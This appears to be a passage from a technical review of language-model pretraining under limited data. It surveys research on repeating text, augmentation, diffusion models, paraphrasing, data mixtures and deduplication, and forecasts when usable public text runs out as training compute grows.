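Developers can also make memorisation harder by altering the text on each pass. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this on models that already had strong weight decay. For each passage, they replaced a random share of the input tokens with a mask symbol and computed the usual next-token loss on both the masked and the original version. Training then minimised

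loss on the original + λ × loss on the masked version,

where λ sets the weight of the second part. The finished model works like any other, but each training step processes the text twice.

With 100 million unique tokens, masking lowered the loss at all five model sizes and with every random seed. The gain grew from 0.006 at 72 million parameters to about 0.03 at 1.4 billion. This gain is much smaller than the one from weight decay, but adds to it. The largest reported gain on a practical test, a rise in accuracy from 45% to 55% on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, is less convincing because random guessing would score 50%.

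To convert the gain into saved data, Xu and colleagues needed a formula for the lowest loss a model can reach on U unique tokens. Hoffmann's formula predicts that extra text helps every model equally, but in Xu's runs larger models gained more. Their alternative, called SoftQ, combines the two shortages before applying the outer power:

L(N, U) = E + [A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α))]^(α/ρ).

When the size term in the brackets is much larger than the data term, extra text hardly changes the total, and when the data term is much larger, a bigger model hardly changes it. The constant ρ sets how sharply the formula switches between these two cases. The formula has the same general shape as Videau and colleagues' formula for new text, but uses unique tokens instead of training tokens.

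SoftQ's typical error on Xu's 20 combinations of model size and data was 0.008, compared with 0.027 for Hoffmann's formula. On Kim's results, the errors were 0.008 and 0.040. By SoftQ's formula, masking helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, at 200 million to 400 million tokens. SoftQ can't be used to divide a compute budget, because it includes neither compute nor epochs and assumes that the developer has already tuned the length of the run. Extrapolating from it is also risky, because its fitted loss with unlimited text and parameters is 0.306, far below the 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated.

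Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared several ways of altering the text, using a model with 150 million parameters and 75 million unique tokens:

| Change during training | Lowest loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Mask 15% of input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
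| Reverse half of the passages | 3.910 | 32 |
| Sometimes predict a token up to five places ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 5%, reverse half and predict ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

The best combination of methods quadrupled the number of useful epochs, but some methods interfere with each other. Replacing 15% of the tokens with random ones while also predicting further ahead gave a loss of 3.995, almost no better than ordinary training. Chen and colleagues suggest that the random tokens destroy the nearby context needed for predicting further ahead.

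These runs used a weight decay of only 0.033, a third of the standard setting, so stronger weight decay might have provided part of the same gain. Xu's results suggest that some of the gain would remain with stronger weight decay.

Chai and Xiong had their tokeniser randomly split some words into different pieces on each pass, so the model saw the same text as a new sequence of tokens. For a model with 45 million parameters, this raised the loss by 0.010 bits per byte at four epochs but lowered it by 0.154 at 16. From four epochs to 16, the loss rose by 0.054 with re-tokenising and by 0.218 without it. The method therefore helps only under heavy repetition, and it adds some compute because the altered splits produce more tokens. These runs used no weight decay or dropout either, so they don't show how much re-tokenising would help a well-regularised model.

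### Why diffusion models tolerate more epochs

Diffusion language models take random masking further. In every epoch, training picks a new masking rate from 0 to 100% for each passage, hides that share of its tokens at random, and has the model predict them from the visible tokens on both sides. An ordinary model predicts each token from the same preceding text in every epoch, so a passage of L tokens gives it about L prediction problems. With masking, the same passage has up to 2^L versions, so the model rarely trains on the same problem twice.

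In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues compared 100 diffusion models with 100 autoregressive models, trained on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million unique tokens, the best diffusion model had a lower loss than the best autoregressive model. The diffusion model trained for 500 epochs, the most they tried for this comparison, and the autoregressive model for 50.

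Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found a similar advantage in benchmark scores. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 96 billion tokens, including repeats. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion. Diffusion overtook ordinary training sooner with larger models and later with more unique text. With well over 1.5 billion unique tokens, diffusion didn't overtake ordinary training within the 96 billion tokens.

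Diffusion models tolerate repetition but require a lot of compute. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite earlier one-epoch comparisons in which diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute as ordinary models to reach the same loss. Generating text also takes more compute, because diffusion models fill in masks over repeated rounds. Ni and colleagues found that diffusion models also eventually overfit when trained for enough epochs on little enough text.

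The size of the advantage depends on how well the ordinary model is regularised. Ni and colleagues reported that input noise and dropout helped ordinary models but didn't close the gap. According to Xu and colleagues, both the Ni and Prabhudesai comparisons used a weight decay of only 0.1. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with stronger settings, on 100 million unique tokens and models with 257 million parameters:

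| Weight decay | Loss, ordinary model | Loss, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The last row suggests that weak regularisation caused most of the earlier gap. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) supports this explanation. In its experiments, random masking was the main source of diffusion's advantage, and dropout and weight decay gave ordinary models similar gains, sometimes enough to beat diffusion. The last row doesn't prove that the ordinary model is better, however, because the reported loss for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss, and Xu and colleagues tuned the strong weight decay on ordinary models only.

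Ni and colleagues also question using held-out loss to decide when to stop training. In their runs, benchmark scores could keep improving after the loss had started to rise. Loss heavily penalises a model for being confidently wrong about some tokens, even if it still ranks the answers to a test question correctly. Qin and colleagues, however, found that loss predicted benchmark results equally well for repeated and paraphrased text. A developer who sees the loss rise should therefore treat it as a warning and check practical tests before stopping, particularly after dozens of epochs.

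### Paraphrases instead of exact repeats

Rewriting the text gives the model new wording as well as new prediction problems. Qin and colleagues used the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2 to produce up to 16 versions of each document in styles such as questions and answers or tables. They trained on the originals and paraphrases together for one epoch, then fitted the effective-data formula they had used for exact repeats.

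With 20 unique tokens per parameter, their constants give these ceilings on the value of the additional tokens, in fresh passes over the original text:

| Parameters | Ceiling for exact repeats | Ceiling for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 | 35 |
| 94 million | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |

Paraphrases were clearly better than exact repeats in models below about 50 million parameters, and clearly worse above about 190 million. With less text per parameter, paraphrases remain competitive in larger models. At 600 million parameters, the confidence intervals for the two methods overlap up to about 8 unique tokens per parameter. Qin and colleagues extrapolate that paraphrasing becomes ineffective for models that have at least 7 billion parameters or are trained on at least four times as much text as Hoffmann's rule recommends. Their largest model is less than a tenth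 of that size, and their ceilings depend on the fitted loss formula that Chai and Xiong criticised.

The comparison also leaves out the compute for writing the paraphrases. Generating a token with a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about 3.4 billion operations, while training a 30-million-parameter model on it takes 0.18 billion. For the small models that benefit most, writing the text takes about 19 times as much compute as training on it, although a developer can reuse the same paraphrases in many runs.

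SmolLM2 was also trained on text outside the limited data set, so its paraphrases could add information that the data set lacks. The quality of SmolLM2 may limit how much its paraphrases help a larger model. Qin and colleagues tested no other paraphraser, and a stronger one could change the point at which exact repeats become the better choice.

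## What changes when only part of the data is repeated?

Developers rarely repeat a whole data set evenly. They mix plentiful web text with smaller sources they value more, such as encyclopedias, code or mathematics, and repeat those sources more often, as Chinchilla's developers did with Wikipedia. Repeating a small subset often enough can damage the whole model. But a scarce source in a large mixture can keep improving the model's predictions of that kind of text for 15 to 20 passes.

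### A small subset that appears many times

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) gave an early warning about repeating part of the data. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In their main experiment, 90% of these were new and 10% came from a small, repeated subset. They varied the subset's size but kept its share of training at 10%, so a smaller subset was repeated more often.

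A model with 800 million parameters did worst when the repeated subset was 0.1% of the training total and appeared about 100 times. Its loss on held-out text was then about as high as that of a model half its size. If the repeated tokens had merely been useless, the harm would have been much smaller, equivalent to losing a tenth of the training text.

The damage was smaller on both sides of this peak. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a large subset seen a few times is too big to memorise, while a tiny one seen thousands of times takes up little of the model's capacity. In between, the model can memorise the subset, but only by using much of its capacity.

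A rough calculation shows why training would favour this. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0, a model half that size about 2.2, and memorised text has a loss of zero. Suppose the larger model memorises the repeated tenth and predicts everything else like the smaller one. Its average training loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98,

which is slightly below 2.0. Training lowers the average, so it can push the model towards memorising even though its predictions of new text get worse.

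Held-out loss can understate the harm from repetition. When only 3% of the training tokens came from the repeated subset, even the most harmful number of passes over it raised the loss by no more than a 15% cut in model size would. But the model did as badly as one with a third of its parameters on a test of copying a passage that had already appeared several times in the context.

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues repeated the experiment with training lengths based on Hoffmann's rule. The subset again supplied 10% of the tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest and largest models gave these results:

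| Parameters | Worst number of passes | Size of the subset | Compute lost at the worst point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | About 1,400 | 50,000 tokens | 19% |
| 344 million | About 155 | 4.5 million tokens | 33% |

The last column means that the larger model could have reached the same loss on new text with a third less compute. The loss rose by only 1% to 4% across the experiments. The percentages in the table are less certain than the existence of the peak, because converting loss to compute relies on a curve fitted to six runs.

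The worst number of passes fell almost in inverse proportion to model size:

R_worst ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁰ / N^0.96.

For a model with 800 million parameters, the formula gives about 66 passes, reasonably close to the 100 or so that Hernandez's team found. For 7 billion parameters it gives about 8, and for 70 billion it gives less than one, which is impossible. The formula must therefore fail at some size, and Chudnovsky and colleagues don't offer it as an exact guide for very large models.

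The peak also appears in linear regression, so it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to language models. In the regression version, the model is given only some of the features that determine the answer, and the hidden ones act like noise. This noise tends to cancel out across different examples, but copies of one example all carry the same noise, so the model can fit it as if it were a real pattern.

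### A scarce source inside a large mixture

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied the case where the developer wants the model to be good at the scarce material. In over 2,000 training runs, they mixed a limited target source with a generic source large enough that it never had to be repeated. The main experiments combined 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with unlimited English. Other experiments used French, Swahili, mathematics, scientific papers or Wikipedia as the target.

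If a share h of the D training tokens comes from a target source with U unique tokens, the number of passes over that source is

R = h × D / U.

The number of passes over the German data that gave the lowest loss on held-out German rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. Even that many passes can take up a very small share of the mixture. For a model with 539 million parameters and 50 million tokens of German, the best share at the end of training was 1.9%, or roughly 20 passes at about 100 training tokens per parameter. Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss on German than smaller ones.

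To predict the best share, Sedova and colleagues used Muennighoff's formula to calculate the effective data of the target source, D_target. They then added the generic text, so the total effective data is

D_eff = (1 − h) × D + τ × D_target,

where τ is the value of a target token relative to a generic one. For a model of fixed size, the loss on the target is

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γ × h.

The last term is a penalty that grows with the target's share, h. Generic text enters the formula as (1 − h) × D, which keeps growing with D after the target's contribution has levelled off.

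Sedova and colleagues describe the generic text as a regulariser. Most of each batch is new, so most updates strengthen patterns that hold across many texts, and memorising German passages does not lower the loss on English. Some of what the model learns from English probably also helps with German.

Like Muennighoff's formula, this one can't predict a rise in loss during training, although loss on German eventually rose when German's share of the training data was too high. The formula is therefore better suited to choosing a share than to deciding when to stop training. Even the shares it recommends are approximate. Developers who used them would have wasted a median of 26% of their training tokens compared with the best share found by experiment. If they had used a formula that counted repeated tokens as new, they would have wasted 88%.

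These results don't contradict Hernandez's, because the two teams measured different losses. Hernandez and colleagues measured loss on general text and compared repeated text with new text of the same kind. Sedova and colleagues measured loss on the target, German, where no new text was left and the alternative to repetition was to show the model less German. A fifteenth pass over German could improve the model's German while making its English slightly worse. A formula for target loss wouldn't include the second effect, so a developer who cares about both kinds of text has to measure both losses. The numbers of passes also differ, since 15 to 20 is well below the 100 or more that did the most damage in models of similar size.

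### Order, concentration and type of text

The order of the repeats affects the loss, even when the numbers of parameters, unique tokens and epochs stay the same. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong trained models with 59 million to 511 million parameters on 1 billion unique tokens in three orders. In the spaced order, the model went through the whole data set before starting again. In the consecutive order, it repeated each block of text several times in a row, which raised the held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Shuffling the blocks within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01.

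Consecutive repetition also nearly eliminated the gap between loss on training text and loss on new text. The models with this small gap were much worse, even though developers often treat a small gap as a sign that a model isn't overfitting.

Spreading the repeats over many passages also helps. Chai and Xiong compared two mixtures with the same number of unique tokens. In one, half of the training tokens came from text that appeared twice, and in the other, a third came from text that appeared four times. Training on the second gave a loss 0.004 bits per byte higher. This is consistent with the peak in Hernandez's experiments. Concentrating the repeats should start to reduce the harm only beyond that peak, and both mixtures use far fewer passes than the worst number for a model of this size (45 million parameters).

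Partial repetition did little damage at these low counts. When half of the training tokens came from a subset that appeared twice, the loss rose by at most 0.004 bits per byte in models from 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters. When the subset appeared eight times, the loss rose by 0.022 to 0.034. No mixture with repeats did better than new text.

Chai and Xiong's runs with growing data sets showed that the best number of epochs is lower for code than for web text. They also trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on each of seven sources, with 200 million unique tokens from each. The loss improved on all seven for at least four epochs. By 16 epochs, the loss on GitHub code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books hadn't risen. The rise was larger for sources with lower entropy, where a few tokens make up more of the text. With weight decay, a model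 might train on code for more epochs before its loss rises.

### Text that repeats the content but not the wording

Counting unique tokens assumes that two passages are different if their wording differs. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that this assumption becomes less true as models improve. They took 1,000 web documents and made altered versions, including translations into Chinese, French and German. For each version, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which training on that text would move the parameters.

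In more capable models, the gradients for a document and its translation were consistently more alike than those for two unrelated English documents, but in weaker models they were often no more alike. A translation therefore teaches a capable model some of what the original has already taught it.

Kazdan and colleagues estimate the effect with a simple formula. If n documents express K distinct meanings, they provide about as much independent information as

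n_eff = n / [1 + ρ × (n − 1)/K]

documents, where ρ measures how similar the gradients are for two texts with the same meaning. Take 10 million documents that express 1 million meanings. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 5 million independent documents, and if ρ is 0.5, about 1.7 million. The same data set is effectively smaller for a more capable model.

Near-duplicates also become more common as a data set grows. Kazdan and colleagues compared 192 million educational web documents that had already been deduplicated. In samples of more than about 10 million documents, each document's closest match was more similar than expected from the trend in smaller samples. In a collection of machine-written text, this happened at about 1 million documents.

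The evidence that near-duplicates harm large models is still indirect. Kazdan and colleagues couldn't train models capable enough to recognise shared meaning, so they trained models with up to 344 million parameters on exact repeats as a worst case. Limited variety did little harm to the smallest models and more harm as model size increased. But a paraphrase or translation also contains new wording, so it should do less harm than an exact copy.

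Ordinary deduplication compares wording, so it removes copies and lightly edited versions but leaves translations. Even so, *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found that models trained on C4 with near-duplicates removed had the lowest perplexity on two other collections of text. Models trained on the original C4 did better only on test passages that had near-copies in the original training data.

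### Filter hard and repeat, or keep more text?

A strict quality filter leaves less text, so the developer has to repeat it more. Muennighoff and colleagues tested several ways to fill a budget of 84 billion training tokens for models with 4.2 billion parameters, and judged them on 19 language tasks:

- Replacing up to half of the text with Python code did no harm, and two of the tasks improved as soon as the mixture included code. With more than half code, scores fell quickly.
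- Keeping the quarter of a larger data set that a model trained on Wikipedia found most predictable, and going over it about twice, improved the scores.
- Removing every document that shared 100 characters with another, and going over the remaining 21 billion tokens four times, didn't help.

The last test replaced accidental repeats with three deliberate ones, so it doesn't show that duplicates are harmless. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend filtering mainly for noisy data. They also suggest that doubling the data with code and then training for four epochs should be as good as having eight times as much unique data. They got that figure by multiplying two separate results. It applies only to language tasks, and it overstates the value of repeated tokens by counting them as equal to new ones.

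The best filter also depends on the length of training. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* for models that match images with captions. Keeping only the best 10% of the data gave much better results in short runs, but once the model had seen each of those examples about 35 times, training on the unfiltered data worked better. The exact crossover may not apply to language models, since image-caption models learn by comparing pairs of examples and developers commonly train them for dozens of epochs.

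For language models, Sedova and colleagues found a similar reversal. Text from the best 5% of a web collection gave the lowest loss in runs of up to about 5 billion tokens, and the best 10% did better in longer runs. At 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the best 10% and 2.80 with the best 1%, which contained only 26 million tokens.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, fitted a formula for choosing such mixtures. They divided web text into six quality bands and treated training as the gradual collection of information from each one:

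information = sum over bands of f × M × log D × (1 − e^(−λR/log D)).

M is the number of unique tokens used from the band, f is how informative those tokens are, λ is the rate at which the model absorbs them, and R is the number of passes. λ grows with model size, so larger models get more from the first pass and less from later ones. The loss falls as the model gets more information.

They then searched for the best mixture from a pool of 500 billion tokens. The numbers of passes follow from the shares they report:

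| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from the best 5% | Passes over it | Share from the next 15% | Passes over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 300 billion | 76% | 9 | 23% | 0.9 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 trillion | 50% | 20 | 49% | 6.6 |
| 7 billion | 300 billion | 55% | 6.6 | 44% | 1.8 |
| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 40% | 16 | 39% | 5.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the training mix should shift from quality towards variety as models get larger and runs get longer. Longer runs do give the best text a smaller share of the mix, but they still repeat it more often, because its share falls more slowly than the run grows.

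The formula predicted losses in new runs with an average error of 0.15%, including models of up to 7 billion parameters, and its recommended mixture beat the alternatives tested on a 2.5-billion-parameter model. But like the effective-data formula, it can't predict when repetition does harm. The table's 20 passes also exceed the roughly 16 in the runs used to fit it. In one pair of runs with 850 million parameters, a mixture that repeated the best 5% about 16 times ended with a higher loss than one that repeated it about 10 times. The loss is calculated on five question-answering benchmarks, so, like Sedova's, it measures performance less on general text than on the material the developer values.

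### Deliberate repetition in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the developers of an open model at the Allen Institute for AI combined deduplication with deliberate repetition, or upsampling. They first cut their web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion by removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages. They note that widely copied documents tend to be of slightly higher quality, so deduplication discards a useful signal. To make up for this, they sorted the remaining text into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality so they could repeat the best of it.

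They also repeated some specialist sources. The average number of passes follows from the token counts:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the training mixture | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Scientific PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| GitHub code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
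| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

Code, mathematics and arXiv papers make up about 10% of Olmo 3's mixture, the same share as the repeated subsets in Hernandez's and Chudnovsky's experiments. Chudnovsky's fit predicts that repetition is most harmful at about 8 passes for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 2 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The number of passes over these sources is close to that range, but the prediction extrapolates from models at least 20 times smaller. It also concerns loss on general text, whereas code and mathematics are repeated to make the model better at code and mathematics.

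## How much further can compute grow once unique text runs short?

Repeating text lets a developer use more compute before text runs out. With U unique tokens and a best ratio of k tokens per parameter, one epoch supports up to C = 6U²/k of compute, so twice as much text supports four times the compute. If repeats were as good as new text, four epochs would allow 16 times as much compute as one epoch, and sixteen epochs would allow 256 times as much.

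Squaring the number of fresh epochs that the repeated text is really worth gives the discounted gain:

| Assumed value of repeats | 4 epochs are worth | Compute allowed | 16 epochs are worth | Compute allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as new | 4 | 16× | 16 | 256× |
| Muennighoff's published formula | 3.7 | 14× | 10.6 | 112× |
| Muennighoff's fit without the discount for excess parameters | 2.9 | 8× | 3.9 | 15× |
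| Qin's formula, 1.4 trillion unique tokens | 1.6 | 2.5× | 1.6 | 2.5× |

Chai and Xiong's measurements suggest that, at the usual compute-optimal ratio, training for four epochs is about as useful as training once on three times as much unique text, which would allow nine times the compute. The figures for sixteen epochs differ too much to use for planning.

If training compute keeps growing at its recent rate, these gains will be used up within a few years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a ninefold gain lasts 1.4 years, a 16-fold gain 1.7 years, and the full 256-fold gain about three and a half years.

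### How much public text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate in *Will we run out of data?* They started with Google's index of about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimated the raw stock of text at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

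Based on filtering experiments, they then assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. They multiplied that amount by three to five because developers can train on it for several epochs. They took Muennighoff's results to suggest that repetition could multiply the data by up to 15, but capped the factor at five because reaching 15 would require a very inefficient training run.

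The resulting effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and already includes repetition. Multiplying it by four to allow for four epochs would count repetition twice and overstate the compute limit 16-fold. Dividing it by four gives roughly 75 trillion unique tokens of usable text.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated when developers would use up the stock of text by averaging two projections of training-set size. One continued the historical growth of 2.4 times a year. The other started from projected compute and assumed 20 tokens per parameter. The median date was 2028, for a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, and the 80% interval was 2026 to 2032.

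The forecast depends heavily on what counts as usable text. A 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The date moved later mainly because the assumptions changed. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be as useful as books and papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold, and counting repetition raised it another two to five times.

姚 (2026) still cites the range of 2026 to 2032 in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* describes a similar range in the AI Index Report 2026. Epoch AI's November 2026 update covers the other part of the forecast, the growth of compute.

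### How close are current models to the limit?

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, about half of the 75 trillion. Such totals can include repeated and machine-written text, so they don't show how much of the web a developer has used.

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would need 41 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or 91 trillion at 100. Part of Grok 4's compute may have gone into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to make successful attempts more likely. That part wouldn't use web text in the same way.

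Smaller runs can also use a lot of text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 13 billion active parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens, or about 1,300 tokens per active parameter. Its training compute comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a three-hundredth of Grok 4's total.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study published in September 2026, puts frontier models at up to 100 times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. Ratios that high are unlikely in the very largest runs. At the top of that range, about 2,000 tokens per parameter, a run with Grok 4's compute would need about 400 trillion tokens, more than the entire effective stock. Villalobos and colleagues noted that models closer to the compute frontier tend to be less overtrained, because overtraining is expensive at that scale.

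### When would the text run out?

Take 75 trillion unique tokens and 20 tokens per parameter. With one epoch, the limit binds at

C = 6 × (7.5 × 10¹³)² / 20 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations.

That is 3.4 times Grok 4's compute. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and at fivefold growth a year, compute grows 3.4-fold in about nine months, which gives April 2026. The same calculation for other assumptions gives:

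| Tokens per parameter | Epochs | Worth in fresh epochs | Compute at the limit | Date on trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | April 2026 |
| 20 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | August 2027 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | January 2028 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | April 2025 |
| 100 | 4 | 3 | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | August 2026 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | January 2027 |

The third row uses the full effective stock of 300 trillion tokens and agrees with Villalobos's median of 2028. Using 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20 makes every date a year earlier, because it cuts the compute at the limit fivefold. Training for four epochs delays the date by 16 to 21 months. Under Qin's formula, however, it would cause almost no delay, because all the repeats together would be worth about a tenth of one pass. This result extrapolates the formula to 75 trillion tokens from data sets of at most 30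 billion.

The size of the stock matters at least as much. At 20 tokens per parameter, an effective stock of 100 trillion tokens would run out in August 2026, and a stock of 1,000 trillion would run out in mid-2029.

Growth in compute is also uncertain. If the fivefold trend had continued, the largest training run would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ operations by September 2026, but the largest known run was still Grok 4's. Developers may have trained larger models without publishing the figures, or growth may have slowed.

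Growth could also slow in the next few years. Epoch AI's dashboard shows that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* explains that the top developers' compute has grown faster than the world total because they started with a small share of it. As that share rises, their growth will depend more on chip production. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year from Grok 4 onwards, the 300 trillion tokens would last until late 2029 instead of January 2028.

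### Putting the extra compute into a larger model

A developer can also keep the text fixed and enlarge the model. Villalobos and colleagues estimated from Hoffmann's formula that this could be equivalent to using up to 100 times more compute before the gains level off.

In the formula for C4, when compute is split optimally between model size and data, the limits on each add equally to the loss. If the text is then fixed, even an infinitely large model can remove only half of the reducible loss. With new text, halving that loss would take 2^(2/0.353), or about 50, times the compute. With the text fixed, matching the gain from a tenfold increase in optimally split compute would take a model about 23 times as large.

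In May 2026 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, proposed combining the two methods. If a developer has only 1/25 of the unique text that the compute-optimal run would use, treating repeats as new would mean training a model of the usual size for 25 epochs. Nesov argued that the best run may instead train a model five times larger for five epochs, which takes the same compute. For a fourfold shortage, he tentatively suggested a model twice as large and two epochs. In both cases, the increase in model size and the number of epochs each equal the square root of the shortage.

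Runs described earlier fit this pattern fairly well. In the table, the shortage is the number of epochs that Hoffmann's formula would call for, and the model's size is relative to the optimum for new text:

| Experiment | Shortage | Size of the best model tested | Epochs | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace and colleagues, 500 million tokens, 10¹⁹ operations | 8× | 1.8× | 5 | 2.8 |
| Same, 2 × 10¹⁹ operations | 10× | 3.1× | 3 | 3.2 |
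| Same team, 250 million tokens, 5 × 10¹⁸ operations | 12× | 2.5× | 5 | 3.5 |
| Chai and Xiong, 1 billion tokens, 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations | 14× | 3.5× | 4 | 3.8 |

None of these runs reaches a 25-fold shortage, and all of them are very small. Nesov made the same objection about scale to his own argument, writing that the measurements behind it, which come from about 10¹⁹ operations, are "not very convincing" about the more relevant scale of 5 × 10²⁹.

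His example at that scale is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about a thirtieth of its parameters for each token. He assumed that the best ratio is 240 tokens per active parameter, which gives 19 trillion active parameters and 4,500 trillion tokens. He thought that 180 trillion unique tokens might be obtainable if half of them weren't text. That is only a twenty-fifth of the tokens required, so the model would instead need 93 trillion active parameters, or 2,800 trillion in total, and would train for five epochs.

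The shortage in this example depends on the assumed ratio of tokens to active parameters. Nesov started from 40 tokens per parameter for ordinary models and multiplied by six for sparsity, but Ludziejewski and colleagues found that sparsity affects the ratio less as compute grows. Without the multiplier, at 40 tokens per active parameter, the run would need 1,800 trillion tokens and the shortage would be tenfold.

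Overfitting could be a bigger problem. The penalty for repetition grows with (R − 1) × N/U. Counting only active parameters, this product is about 2 in Nesov's example, well within the range of existing experiments. But Xue's experiments suggest that total parameters matter instead, which would make it 62. The closest comparison is Kim's largest model, at 49, which kept improving only because the team used about 30 times the standard weight decay. So the plan might work, but probably not with ordinary training settings.

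Nesov estimated that the model would also be expensive to use, costing about 100 times as much per input token as a model with 800 billion active parameters. He judged it borderline practical on hardware that might be available from 2028. A training run of 5 × 10²⁹ operations would come in late 2029 if compute keeps growing fivefold a year, or in early 2033 if it grows 2.5-fold a year.

### Does a shortage of text slow AI progress?

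Lovelace and colleagues assume there is a shortage, writing that "Data, not compute, is the bottleneck." The International AI Safety Report 2026, as 姚 describes it, makes the more cautious claim that high-quality language data is limited, so a lack of it may constrain future development.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* provides some of the best experimental evidence that data matters this much. It takes one published training recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, trains small models with combinations of them, and compares the models on fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data needed 12.0 times less compute than the oldest to reach the same performance, while the newest recipe needed only 3.7 times less than the oldest.

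Most of the data sets were different selections from the same Common Crawl web pages, so better selection draws on a finite stock of text. The authors warn that progress in pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text) will stall if synthetic data can't extend that stock, though they have no particular reason to expect that it can't. They also think careful selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text as well.

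Signs of weaker returns appeared before 2026. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites reports from late 2024 that larger pre-training runs no longer brought worthwhile gains, and the disappointed reaction to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025. A shortage of text is only one possible explanation, because scaling laws predict small gains from each increase in compute even when text is unlimited.

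Those who expect progress to continue point to several substitutes for public text:

- **Synthetic data.** By one report, OpenAI's models were already generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues consider synthetic data among the most promising options, but the evidence they cite is strongest in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the output. Repeated training on a model's own output can make later models less varied and less accurate, though mixing in human text reduces the problem.
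- **Other media.** They put the stock of images at the equivalent of 300 trillion text tokens and that of video at 1,350 trillion. They judged that too little to prevent a shortage, and it's unclear how much either would improve a model's use of language.
- **Private text.** Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but it would violate users' privacy, and competing companies control the data.
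- **Paid writing.** Ten million people typing all day could produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

Reinforcement learning has made the most visible difference so far. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more high-quality text, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

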